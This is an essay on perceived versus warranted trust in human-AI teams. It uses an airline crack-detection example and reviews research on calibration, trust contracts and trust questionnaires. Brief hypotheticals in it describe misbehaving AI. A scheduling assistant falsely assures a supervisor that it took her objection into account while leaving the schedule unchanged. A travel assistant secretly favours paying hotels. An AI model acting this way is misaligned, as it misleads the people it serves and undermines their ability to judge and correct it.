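# Perceived Trust and Warranted Trust as Design Targets for Human-AI Teams

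## What perceived trust, trustworthiness and warranted trust mean

Perceived trust is how much people say or feel they trust a system, whether or not it deserves that trust. Warranted trust is trust that people hold because the system deserves it, so it would change if the system got better or worse. Designers of AI that works alongside human staff can aim for either, and they disagree about which they should choose. The distinction grew out of older research on automation in aircraft, ships and factories, where some operators had accidents because they relied on their machines too much, and others refused to use equipment that worked. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) lists a 1987 model by Muir among the early attempts to calibrate people's trust in decision aids. It also reports that the field still has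 no single definition of appropriate trust.

Suppose an airline uses an AI system to flag faults, especially cracked blades, in photographs of the inside of jet engines. Mechanics review what it flags and decide whether the engine may fly. The airline tested the system on its short-haul jets, where it caught nearly every crack. It then installs the same system for its long-haul jets, whose engines have different blades, and nobody repeats the test. The screen looks the same, and the mechanics trust the system as much as before. Asking them how much they trust it will not show whether it can find a crack in a long-haul engine.

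The mechanics and the AI form a human-AI team, which *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) defines as at least one person and one AI agent who work towards a shared goal, have different roles and depend on each other in some way. Everyone in the hangar wants engines that are safe to fly. The AI screens and the mechanics decide, and the mechanics depend on the AI because they may never notice a crack that it misses.

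### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Researchers on AI mostly draw on two older definitions of trust. In *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on how people work with machines, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, specifically the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. The management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define it as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to an intention. In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) show how the two are related. People form an impression of how trustworthy a system is, weigh it against the risk of managing without the system, and then decide whether to depend on it. For example, a driver may sincerely say she trusts her navigation system and still stay on her usual road in rush hour.

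Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, and trust is only one of its causes. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions lead to behaviour, but workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect behaviour. A mechanic who trusts the AI may still reinspect a blade because the rules require it, while a colleague who distrusts it may accept its all-clear when a departure is due. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system. This helped people judge the system's reliability but did little to change their willingness to take its advice.

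Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, which demands the ability to tell the two apart. If the AI is right about nine blades in ten, a mechanic who accepts every verdict will also be right about nine in ten, but she will not know which verdicts are wrong. A crew that can identify the wrong verdicts may achieve complementarity, in which the team does better than either the person or the AI alone. Lee and See regard this as a possible benefit of appropriate trust.

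Trustworthiness is the system's capacity to do what people rely on it to do, and it stays the same whatever the mechanics think of the system. Some researchers define it more broadly. Tielman and colleagues point to a common model from research on human trust that adds integrity and benevolence to ability, and they argue that trustworthiness can depend partly on who is doing the trusting, because benevolence depends on shared values. For an AI that looks for cracks, capacity covers most of what matters. Where fairness or privacy matters too, it can be treated as another capability the system must have, as in the next set of definitions.

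### What a person trusts a system to do

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) has the most exact definitions. They start with the contract, a term taken from the philosophers Hawley and Tallant. A contract is the specific behaviour that someone trusts the system to deliver, such as "flags every cracked blade". It need not be a legal document. Users often assume a contract that the developer never meant to offer, so Jacovi and colleagues want developers to state their contracts openly.

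A system can have many contracts and keep only some of them. The psychologist Robert Hoffman has said that he trusted his word processor with simple documents but fully expected it to crash on long ones full of images. The question of whether he trusted the program has no useful answer until the task is specified. In the hangar, "flags every cracked blade" and "flags only cracked blades" are also different contracts. A system that flags every blade, cracked or not, keeps the first contract perfectly but is useless under the second.

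A contract also depends on its context of use: the users, tasks, data, stakes and conditions in which the system works. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a medical classifier that does well on samples like those in its training data but badly on samples with features that were rare there, although the contract looks identical in both cases. The airline has changed the context in a similar way. The contract, "flags every cracked blade", is the same in both hangars, but the blades are different, so the system may fulfil it in one hangar and break it in the other. Being trustworthy on short-haul engines doesn't make the system trustworthy on other engines.

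A person trusts a system to keep a contract if she perceives it as trustworthy with respect to that contract and accepts vulnerability to what it does. To accept vulnerability, she must regard some outcome as both bad and possible. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score, for example, knows that the score could be wrong and that the borrower could then default. If the mechanics examined every blade by hand whatever the AI reported, they would not be vulnerable to a crack it missed, so this definition of trust would not apply. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that an experiment that only asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

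A person distrusts a system when she believes it will not keep the contract and therefore refuses to be vulnerable to it. A mechanic on her first day who has no view of the system neither trusts nor distrusts it.

### What makes trust warranted

Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues explain this causation in terms of intervention, so it must be possible, at least in theory, to change the person's trust by changing the system's ability to keep the contract. They propose testing this by degrading or improving a model and measuring whether trust changes. Trust is unwarranted if it would stay the same regardless of the system's ability.

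Jacovi and colleagues use a polished interface as their main illustration. A developer with a large budget can pay for both a polished interface and an accurate model, so the two tend to occur together, but the interface does not make the predictions more accurate. If a user trusts the model because of its interface, that trust would survive even if an engineer ruined the predictions. If the user trusts the model because its predictions have been good, ruining them would damage the trust, and this dependence makes it warranted. As a real example, Jacovi and colleagues cite work by Ghassemi and others in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

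A trust cue is anything a user takes as a sign of trustworthiness, such as polish, a confident tone or a test result. Many cues have little to do with the contract. Lee and See review studies of web pages in which cool colours and a balanced layout induced trust. In these studies, a formal photograph of the author also made a research article seem more trustworthy, while an informal one made it seem less trustworthy.

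Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two better grounds for trust. Trust is intrinsic when a user understands how the system really reaches its decisions and finds that this matches her own idea of sound reasoning. A mechanic might see, for instance, that the AI responds to the edge of a crack and ignores glare from the lamp. Extrinsic trust is based on the system's behaviour: test scores, a record in service, or the opinion of an expert who has examined it. They describe extrinsic trust as, in essence, trust in the evaluation. It is sound only if the test cases resemble the cases the user will meet later.

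The airline's test meets that condition for short-haul engines. If the system had been poor at finding cracks in them, it would have scored low and the mechanics would have trusted it less. The test doesn't meet the condition for long-haul engines, because the system could miss every crack in a long-haul blade and still get the same score. So when the same crew relies on this score, their trust is warranted for short-haul engines but unwarranted for long-haul ones. Experience may eventually correct this as mechanics learn what the system misses, though a missed crack can take a long time to come to light.

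The mechanics may trust the AI because they trust the company that made it, a common source of trust that the definition leaves out. Jacovi and colleagues treat this as indirect trust between people, and they think that asking whether it is warranted has no clear meaning in their scheme. This leaves a gap, since reputation surely matters when an airline buys equipment. Tielman and colleagues list separating trust in an AI from trust in the people behind it among the field's open problems.

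### Calibrated trust and trust that is right by luck

Trust is calibrated when its level matches the system's actual capability, whatever caused the trust. Warranted trust, as Jacovi and colleagues define it, is different, because trust in a trustworthy system can still be unwarranted. Many writers nevertheless treat the two terms as near-synonyms, and Jacovi and colleagues note that warranted trust is sometimes called calibrated trust.

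Suppose the AI happens to work as well on long-haul engines as on short-haul ones. The mechanics trust it highly and it deserves high trust, so their trust is calibrated. But they trust it because the screen looks familiar, so the match between their trust and the AI's performance is luck. If a software update later ruins the system's performance on long-haul blades, the screen will still look familiar and their trust will stay high. A survey taken before the update could not distinguish this crew from one whose trust rested on good evidence.

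Trust can also be warranted to some degree when its level is wrong. A crew's confidence might rise and fall with the system's performance but always be somewhat too high, perhaps because the crew remembers the system's dramatic catches more easily than its quiet misses. That trust is partly warranted because performance causes it, at least in part. Jacovi and colleagues concede that sorting trust into warranted and unwarranted is unrealistic, since trust is a matter of degree, so their proposed test uses the amount of change in trust to measure how much of it is warranted.

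Crossing the level of trust with the system's trustworthiness gives four situations, shown here for the contract "flags every cracked blade".

| | The system can keep the contract | The system cannot keep the contract |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | The level fits. The trust is warranted only if the system's ability produced it. | Over-trust, which leads to misuse: mechanics clear engines on the word of a system that misses cracks. |
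| **Low trust** | Under-trust, which leads to disuse: mechanics ignore a system that would have found cracks for them. | The level fits. This is warranted distrust if the system's failings produced it. |

"Misuse" and "disuse" come from a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley. Lee and See illustrate misuse with pilots who let an autopilot fly an Airbus A320 into a crash, and disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. Warranted distrust is often useful. Jacovi and colleagues argue that a system that keeps every relevant contract may be too hard to build, but that people can still get good results from a flawed one if they distrust it where it is weak.

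The table leaves out how well the mechanics would do without the AI. Wisniewski and colleagues object on this ground to any definition of appropriate trust that only compares perceived with actual trustworthiness. In their example, an outdated navigation system suggests a detour to a driver who has left enough time for her usual motorway commute. She may judge the system's quality correctly and still be wrong to follow it, because she underrates her own ability to find the way. They therefore ask whether using the AI was the right decision, given the real prospects with and without it. By that standard, a mechanic with perfectly calibrated trust in the AI could still rely on it too much if she underrated what she could see for herself.

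Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust fits a system. Calibration is the match between a person's level of trust and the system's capabilities. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability; with poor resolution, a large drop in the AI's performance produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system (functional specificity) or a particular moment or situation (temporal specificity). Resolution is closer than calibration to warranted trust, because resolution and warranted trust both concern whether trust changes when the system does. The hangar crew's trust mainly lacks specificity, because the crew holds one level of trust for the whole system when it needs a separate one for each type of engine. People can make such distinctions. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one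 automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

### Knowing where a system fails

Whether a user should trust an AI to be correct depends on more than its average accuracy, as Jacovi and colleagues show with a simple case. Suppose a model chooses between two possible answers and is right half the time, no better than a coin flip. A user who knows only this seems to have no reason to trust it to be correct. But if an explanation of the model reveals that it tends to be right on some kinds of case and wrong on others, the user can tell in advance which answers to believe, even though its average accuracy is still 50%.

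Suppose the hangar crew has 1,000 photographs, half of compressor blades and half of turbine blades, and has time to examine 500 by hand. Assume that hand inspection never errs. A patchy system gives the right verdict on 90% of the compressor blades and 10% of the turbine blades. Mechanics who know this examine all the turbine blades themselves and accept the AI's verdict on the rest, so 50 errors get through. An even system gives the right verdict on 80% of both kinds, and its errors follow no visible pattern. The mechanics can only choose their 500 photographs at random, so about 100 of its 200 errors get through. The patchy system therefore leaves about half as many errors, even though its average accuracy is 50% and the even system's is 80%.

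The advantage disappears if the mechanics do not know the pattern, or if the pattern changes when the system moves to another engine. Jacovi and colleagues therefore redescribe trust in a model's correctness as depending on the user's access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The patchy system breaks the contract "judges every blade correctly" but comes close to keeping the contract "judges compressor blades correctly", and the crew can work with the narrower contract.

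Older research on automation supports the idea that it matters whether failures are predictable. In studies that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results hurt operators' trust more than a large fault with a constant error, and people kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. Pilots who knew that a display predicting aircraft paths was only partly reliable adjusted their trust accordingly and divided their attention sensibly between the predictions and the raw data.

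## The arguments over whether to aim for trust or trustworthiness

The company that built the airline's crack-detection system could raise the mechanics' trust in two ways. It could train the system on long-haul blades and show the mechanics the new test results, or it could leave the system as it is and change the screen so that its results look more certain. A survey of the mechanics might find the same rise in trust after either change. Those who want trustworthiness as the design target say that only the retraining is an improvement. Their critics mostly agree that changing the screen is not, but they think a designer who ignores the mechanics' attitude will build good tools that people don't use or use badly.

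### The case against aiming for trust

In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC and in later work, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that people need to trust trustworthy people and institutions and no others, and that they need evidence they can judge to do this. She rejects the aim, common among public figures, of simply increasing trust, because people who trust a swindler would be better off trusting him less. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) applies the same premise to AI: being trusted does not make anyone trustworthy, so trust is desirable only when its recipient deserves it.

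If this is right, whether a designer should try to increase trust depends on the crew, since more trust helps a crew that under-trusts its system and harms one that over-trusts it. The designer can't tell which kind of crew she has until she finds out what the system can do.

O'Neill's principle still allows a designer to aim for well-placed trust. Giacomo Zanotti, a philosopher at the Politecnico di Milano, goes further in the journal *AI & Society* and argues that actual trust should not be a goal of responsible design. His summary of the argument appears in OwnYourAI's *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted*, a vendor's page about the paper. He argues that trust responds to many contextual and non-rational influences that may have little to do with how trustworthy a system is. Manzini and colleagues cite research that supports him. In some of it, human-like behaviour made up for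 low reliability in users' eyes, and people tended to see more autonomous systems as more competent. Zanotti doesn't need to show that trust is always irrational, because a rise in trust is poor evidence of a better system if a designer can change trust without changing the system's ability.

He also considers some common ways of fostering trust ethically questionable and hard to reconcile with the idea of trustworthy AI. OwnYourAI's main example is human-like features, which can partly deceive users about what the system is. Commercial incentives make this worse. Kara, in an essay for a research institute on AI ethics in Munich, complains that developers stop asking whether a system should be trusted and ask how to make people want to trust it. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) proposes that regulators should hold developers to account by separating how trustworthy a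 model is from how its makers present it. It also warns that novices and people working under mental strain are more vulnerable to misleading cues.

This complaint is about how developers raise trust, and they can do so honestly by publishing good test results. But a developer who aims only for trust has no reason to choose test results over a friendly voice if the voice costs less and raises trust as much.

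Zanotti's last point is that trust can lead people to rely on a system without monitoring it, even though the system's risks may be serious and are often largely unknown. Unlike his other points, this one also counts against warranted trust. Mechanics whose trust in the AI was warranted when they formed it may stop checking its verdicts, and then they will not notice if an update makes it worse.

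The human-factors engineer Matthew Bolton objects instead that trust is too vague to engineer for. An engineer can specify that a system must find 99 of every 100 cracks, test whether it does, and trace a shortfall to part of the design. A requirement that the crew trust the system is harder to work with, because "trust" could mean a feeling, an intention or a habit, and each may respond to a different change.

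*What is trust in technology?*, from the University of Cambridge, describes how its author's team struggled to sort papers for a 2019 annotated bibliography on trust in AI because most were about virtually unrelated problems. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, finds that European law is also loose about what trust means. The EU's AI Act uses the term "trustworthy AI" without a systematic account of trust, and refers to earlier guidelines that borrow a definition under which trust can be a set of beliefs, a willingness to depend on someone, or both. *Trusting as an Emergent* (2024) questions the approach of listing the factors that influence trust and then designing trust in, and suggests treating trusting as something that emerges over time.

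Trustworthiness can be just as vague as trust, however. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) cites a survey in which the most common requirements were fairness, explainability, accountability and privacy. Each of these needs a definition before anyone can test it. Designers who object to "trust" because it is vague therefore gain little by switching to "trustworthiness" unless they also set a specific contract, such as "flags every cracked blade".

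### Why people still want trust

A trustworthy system does no good if nobody uses it. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) argues that users do not automatically trust a trustworthy system, so work on trustworthiness will not achieve its own goals if it ignores how users come to trust. For example, doubling the accuracy of an aircraft fault detector could bring no benefit if mechanics remember the old version and dismiss the new one's warnings.

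Manzini and colleagues describe how too little trust can harm people. Those who refuse a capable assistant may lose productivity, personalised teaching or good advice, and even access to healthcare or government benefits if the assistant controls it. Older people and communities harmed by earlier technologies may distrust AI more, so refusal could widen existing inequalities.

These losses occur only when the system people refuse is a good one, so this reply supports warranted trust but not trust as such. An employer can also get people to use a system they don't trust by making its use compulsory. But a mechanic who distrusts the AI she is required to run can inspect every blade again herself, and the airline then pays for both the AI's inspection and hers.

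That waste prompts another reply, that trust lets teammates monitor each other less. The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo describes trusting as delegating a task and not supervising it. On this account, less monitoring is part of what trust is for. A surgeon who watched the anaesthetist's every move could not operate. Donati (2024), in *Human-AI interactions*, quotes the philosopher Fabio Fossa making a similar point, that artificial agents now take an active part in organising work, as people do, so it is easy to see why trust may seem necessary.

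Zanotti and Taddeo describe the same behaviour but disagree about whether it is a danger or a benefit. That depends on how good the system is and on who would notice if it got worse. Partial monitoring can keep much of the benefit. Suppose the AI screens 200 blades a day and a mechanic needs three minutes to examine one by hand. Rechecking them all would take ten hours, while rechecking a random 20 would take one. If the AI normally gets 1% of blades wrong and an update raises this to 10%, a sample of 20 will contain at least one error on about 88% of days, up from 18%. After a few days the mechanics would have good reason to suspect a change. They can therefore trust the AI with most individual blades and still adjust that trust if its performance changes. Like the argument about unused tools, this one supports only warranted trust, because checking a bad system less lets more errors through.

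Medicine supplies an argument for aiming for trust itself. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* explains that trust between patients and doctors has instrumental value, because patients who trust their doctor will describe their symptoms openly, and intrinsic value, which reflects the doctor's duty to act in the patient's interest. It is uncertain how much of this carries over to AI, because openness helps only when the listener is trustworthy, and the intrinsic value seems to require a listener who has duties. Manzini and colleagues warn that people who trust an assistant too much may tell it private things that criminals could later obtain and use for fraud.

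### Trust as a working relationship

The most developed defence of aiming for trust treats it as a relationship that two agents build by working together. It appears in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, engineering and medicine. The committee relies heavily on a 2021 paper by Erin Chiou and John Lee (Lee also wrote the earlier review with See). In Chiou and Lee's model, a person and an automated agent interact repeatedly while each pursues goals, and the outcome of each interaction affects how they deal with each other next time. The committee thinks studies of whether people rely on a machine under risk are useful but miss this process.

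They also miss disagreements about goals. Most research on trust in teams assumes that everyone wants the same thing, but the committee was concerned with military operations, where a squadron leader's local aims can conflict with a wider strategy as new information arrives. An AI with more information than the squadron leader might recommend something that looks wrong to her, and she may distrust it even though it performs well. Evidence of its accuracy would not resolve the disagreement, because she and the AI are pursuing different aims.

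The committee therefore wants designers to look beyond transparency and explanation to directability, meaning that each party can influence what the other does. It suggests that responsivity, which Chiou and Lee define as how effectively the automation adapts to the person and the situation, may be even more useful. In the hangar, a mechanic might tell the AI to rephotograph a doubtful blade from another angle, and the AI might send its urgent findings first when the crew is short of time. An explanation of why the AI flagged the blade would be useful, but it would not by itself let her change what the AI does next.

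Chiou and Lee also separate coordination from cooperation. Coordination concerns the timing and arrangement of joint decisions, such as who inspects which engine first. Cooperation is needed when the parties' goals differ and someone has to give something up. For example, an AI that plans departures cooperates with one that plans inspections when it accepts a late flight so that the mechanics can finish. The committee recommends measuring cooperation as a sign of trust. It mentions "strain tests", situations in which a teammate can help only by sacrificing something, and reports that people trust each other more after passing one.

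To find out where trust matters, Chiou and Lee lay out each situation as a small grid showing what each party can do, what results from each combination of choices, and how much one party's result depends on the other's choice. This reveals cases that comparing trust with capability would miss. Suppose a mechanic would find 95 of 100 cracked blades by hand and an AI would find 90. She has time to check either the blades or the fuel lines, where she would find 40 faults, and no AI checks the fuel lines. If she checks the blades, she finds 95 faults. If she leaves the blades to the AI and checks the fuel lines, they find 130 between them. She is right to rely on the AI even though she correctly believes it is worse than she is at finding cracks, provided that a missed crack is no more serious than a missed fuel-line fault.

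The grids also show when calibration makes no difference. If the mechanic and the AI tend to miss the same cracks, knowing when to doubt the AI will not help her, because her own judgement fails in those cases too. Chiou and Lee cite this as one reason studies have found that calibrated trust does not always improve a team's performance.

Much of the committee's case consists of its own judgement and a list of research it would like to see. The committee gives good reasons to study responsive systems but does not establish that teams with such systems do better. It also does not recommend that designers try to make people feel more trust. It defends trust as a process of adjustment between teammates, but that process can go wrong. For example, a scheduling assistant might thank a supervisor for her objection and assure her that it has taken the objection into account, but leave the schedule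 unchanged. If she trusts the assistant because it is courteous, her trust is unwarranted.

Responsiveness can be part of trustworthiness. For example, a system's contract might be to change the schedule when the supervisor overrules it, and a developer can test whether it does. Negotiated goals are harder to accommodate because the parties may have to rewrite the contract while they work. A test before deployment can show that a system accepts a new instruction, but it cannot cover every agreement that a crew and its AI might reach later.

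### Why trustworthiness depends on the setting

The crack detector's trustworthiness depends on which blades it examines. Trustworthiness can also depend on what people want from a system. In a military example from Wood, a peacekeeping force on a humanitarian mission may find a highly lethal attack drone deeply untrustworthy, because the drone is unlikely to help the mission. A regular army fighting another army may find the same drone very trustworthy, because it kills enemies capably and reliably.

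Even when two users want the same thing, a system with the same error rates can meet the contract for one and not the other, because faults are more common in some places. Suppose a system flags 95% of cracked blades and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. In a workshop that receives badly worn engines, 100 blades in every 1,000 are cracked. The system flags 95 of them along with 45 sound blades, so about two flags in three are real. On a fleet of nearly new engines, only one blade in 1,000 is cracked. The system will probably flag it, along with about 50 sound blades, so about one flag in 50 is real. The contract "a flagged blade is probably cracked" therefore holds in the workshop but not on the new fleet.

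A test designed for one kind of work may also measure the wrong thing in another. One proposed set of standard criteria for evaluating AI systems concentrated on the credibility of the information they provide. The National Academies committee considers that focus less suitable for systems that control access to computer networks, plan logistics or manage resources.

Wood draws the stronger conclusion that no single scale of trustworthiness can rank two systems. He relies on work by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who studied how ordinary people use words about trust and found four groups of meaning: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. They call the first two performance trust and the last two moral trust. People usually care more about performance when they deal with machines, but Everett, Claessens and colleagues, who reviewed the psychology of trust in AI, also conclude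 that it involves both kinds of trust.

These qualities can conflict. Wood compares two systems for aiming weapons. One finds and hits enemy vehicles very reliably but does not account for nearby civilians. The other hits fewer targets because its designers made it hold back when civilians are at risk, as the laws of war often require. To score both systems on a single scale, someone would have to decide how many missed vehicles equal one spared bystander, and the final score would not show that decision. Reporting the results separately is more informative and lets the people responsible for the mission judge them.

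Wood proposes that soldiers, doctors and others who work with opaque AI in dangerous settings should think of themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with dogs. Handlers need to understand what their animal does well and badly, and they remain responsible for the results of using it. He uses the analogy as a starting point, accepts that machines and dogs differ in many ways, and hopes that people will eventually treat these systems as collaborators. He thinks such teams need trust, but he argues against rating it, or the system, with one number.

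The setting includes the people who control a system as well as its data and tasks. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* argues that someone affected by an AI may have good reason to distrust it, even if it is well designed, when its social context suggests that others are using it against her interests. If the airline used the crack detector's records to discipline mechanics who disagreed with the detector, a mechanic could think it excellent at finding cracks and still be right to distrust it.

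### Competence and alignment as separate grounds

Manzini and colleagues, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, develop this division for AI assistants that plan and carry out tasks for their users. They distinguish competence, the ability to do what a system is supposed to do, from alignment, which means serving the user's values and interests. Alignment in this sense covers integrity and benevolence, which the older model of human trust adds to ability. Someone who trusts an assistant is usually also trusting the company that built it. Her trust can therefore go wrong in four ways, since the assistant and the company may each lack competence or alignment.

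| Object of trust | Trust in its competence fails when | Trust in its alignment fails when |
|---|---|---|
| **The assistant** | A user lets it manage her finances, which it does badly, and she lacks the knowledge to notice. | A medical assistant learns from a forum of non-experts and gives persuasive but unsafe advice. |
| **The developer** | A company cannot provide the technical assurances of safety that its users take for granted. | A company designs a travel assistant to favour hotels and airlines that pay for the privilege. |

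The travel assistant shows why a test of competence is not enough. It may understand every request and make every booking correctly. These results would give a user good evidence that it can book holidays but none about whose interests it serves. She might never find out, because she does not see the cheaper hotels that it leaves out. Manzini and colleagues point out that the developer knows much more than the user about what the assistant is trying to achieve.

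The missing information can become part of a contract, such as "ranks hotels only by the user's preferences". An auditor could test this by changing which hotels pay and seeing whether the ranking changes. Competence and alignment can therefore both be stated in a contract and checked, but they need different checks, and passing one is little evidence of passing the other. Alignment is harder when users cannot say exactly what they want, or when several users want different things. Manzini and colleagues mention assistants that must choose a restaurant for people with different tastes, or compete with each other for concert tickets.

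They separate two meanings of justified trust. In the first, a person's trust is justified if the system is trustworthy. In the second, it is justified if the person's evidence gives good reason to think so. They mostly use the second meaning, because users have only evidence to go on. Trust can be justified in the second sense but not the first, as when an airline trusts a faulty system because a careful and honest test report missed the fault.

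Manzini and colleagues recommend drawing evidence of trustworthiness from the assistant's design, the developer's practices and independent oversight. As this evidence accumulates, users have less need to trust, because trust matters most where people are uncertain. They accept that such evidence can only signal trustworthiness, not fully prove it. Their paper is a philosophical argument informed by earlier studies, and in 2024 they called it speculative because the highly capable assistants they had in mind did not yet exist. They explain what users would need to know about competence and alignment, but they do not test whether users would make good use of that information.

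### Whether people can trust an AI or only rely on it

Some philosophers think the whole debate misuses the word "trust". They distinguish it from reliance, which is predicting what something will do and acting on the prediction, as a person relies on a shelf to hold books. Trust also involves a belief about motives or commitments, so a trusted person can betray the one who trusts them. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". Zanotti and Schiaffonati quote him in *Keep Trusting* before defending the term. *In AI We Trust* argues more fully that AI has no emotions and cannot be responsible for its actions, so it fails the conditions of accounts of trust that require either. AI satisfies the "rational" account, which is about predicting performance, but the paper denies that this is a kind of trust.

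One reply is that trust in AI differs from trust between people. *Beyond the algorithm* summarises a proposal by Zanotti and his co-authors that trust in AI requires reliability and ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy, but not goodwill. It also reports Fossa's objection that people who act as if they trust a machine that works well may still be making a mistake. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI*, add that the critics assume trustworthy AI is linked in a particular way to trust between people, and that the word "trust" is used literally. Rejecting either assumption answers the critics. Zanotti can therefore defend the phrase "trustworthy AI" and still oppose trust as a design goal.

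Manzini and colleagues accept that attributing motives to AI may be a mistake, but they keep the word "trust" because people are uncertain about what complex systems will do and are vulnerable to them. They also describe a third attitude, confidence, in which someone knows nothing about a person's motives but believes that laws, certificates and professional rules will make that person behave properly. For example, a passenger who boards a plane without knowing the mechanics has confidence in them.

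For design, the dispute mainly affects how developers present a system. If AI is only something to rely on, a human-like manner invites users to expect loyalty that the system does not have. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, which draws on Singapore's experience, recommends talking about the reliability of medical AI and, where appropriate, warning users not to treat it as a person. Users would then place their trust in the developers and health workers who can answer for the results. Manzini and colleagues are more open to a friendly manner. They think an AI tutor might behave sociably so that children will work with it, provided that the children do not form false beliefs about its competence or alignment.

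The dispute has much less effect on testing. A developer who speaks only of reliance must still state what the system will do, test it under realistic conditions, and find out whether users rely on it for good reasons.

### Decisions that have no right answer to check

People can match their trust to a system's capability only if someone can establish how capable it is. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that this is not possible for many important decisions. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in thick fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool correctly tells her that the left path is shorter and recommends it for that reason. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. The tool was accurate and she was right to believe it, but that is little help in judging whether she made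 a good decision.

Benk and Sokol claim that researchers took the idea of calibrated trust from industrial automation, where it worked well, and applied it to medicine, law and personal advice without checking that it still fits. They use a distinction from decision theory between small worlds and large worlds. In a small world, people can list the options and possible outcomes, and they know the probabilities or can find them out. In a large world, no one can know the outcomes, or sometimes even the present situation. They note that the statistician Leonard Savage, whose work underlies much of modern decision theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply expected-utility reasoning to large worlds.

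Critics say calibration assumes that someone knows the right answers. The hiker can find out which path is shorter, but nobody could have told her which path would spare her an injury. Her story is less damaging to the idea of a contract than it first appears, because the tool promised the shortest path, not a safe one, and delivered it. Her trust fitted that contract, but she needed a different one. Stating the contract openly, as Jacovi and colleagues recommend, might have warned her. She would still have had to decide which contract she wanted on a foggy hillside with a storm coming, and that was the difficult part of her decision.

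They also say that calibration needs a stable standard, while an AI may change the beliefs, preferences or goals of the person judging it. Imagine a hospital planning assistant that reports mainly on waiting times. After a year, the hospital's managers may care more about waiting times than they used to, and they may rate the assistant more highly even though its advice is no better. This is a problem for warranted trust as well, because an experimenter cannot degrade a system to see whether trust falls without a settled idea of "worse". The managers could write down their aims before they begin, but those aims may be poor ones because, as Benk and Sokol point out, people often work out what they want while deciding.

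Benk and Sokol's remaining objection is that calibration assumes the choice is already defined. They distinguish choosing among options, choosing a strategy for deciding, and working out what the goals and options are. Following an AI's advice is a form of delegation, which is only one strategy. The hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, climbed to higher ground, turned back or asked a more experienced walker. A study that records only whether she accepted the recommendation would miss all of these. Benk and Sokol cite earlier work on decision quality, according to which choosing is nearly trivial once someone has set out the problem, so such a study may examine the easiest part of the decision.

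They consider the reply that researchers just need a better formal theory of reliance, such as one based on statistical decision theory, and answer that these theories work only when the decision problem is already settled. They also admit that their alternative is hard to apply, because judging the quality of the process would sometimes mean calling the hiker's choice a success despite her head injury, which most people would find absurd. They do not claim that trust is irrelevant. They offer no experiment showing that teams decide better when designers follow their approach.

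The objection limits where calibration applies, but much of human-AI teams' work falls within that limit. Whether a blade is cracked is a small-world question, because someone can take the engine apart and look. Whether the airline should retire that engine type is closer to a large-world question, because it depends on future fuel prices, passenger demand and what the airline wants to become. An AI that helps with the second question can still keep narrow contracts, such as quoting maintenance costs correctly or listing every option that the safety rules permit. The airline can test whether the AI keeps those contracts and trust it accordingly, but the airline will need another way to judge whether it asked the right question.

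## What questionnaires and surveys of trust can show

Perceived trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. A typical questionnaire, or scale, is a list of statements about a system that people rate from 1 to 7. Researchers average the ratings into a score, so one careless answer or odd reading of a statement affects the result less than it would with a single rating.

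### The main scales

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues introduced the most widely used scale of trust in automation in a 1998 report for the US Air Force, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. A journal version followed in 2000. The scale is a checklist of 12 statements. Five express suspicion, such as that the system is deceptive, and seven are favourable, such as that the user is confident in the system or finds it dependable.

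*Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) describes how Jian's team built the checklist. University students rated how closely various words related to trust in general, to trust between people and to trust in automated systems. The team then grouped the words statistically and built the checklist from the groups, but did not validate it. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of scales found no account of how the team turned single words into full statements. They also noted that the word groups seem to match those for trust between people, even though the checklist is meant to measure trust in machines.

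The checklist combines different kinds of trust in one score. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out that the checklist includes statements about both reliability and integrity. If the airline began using the crack detector's records to discipline mechanics, their scores might fall even though the detector found cracks as well as ever, and the airline couldn't tell why from the scores alone.

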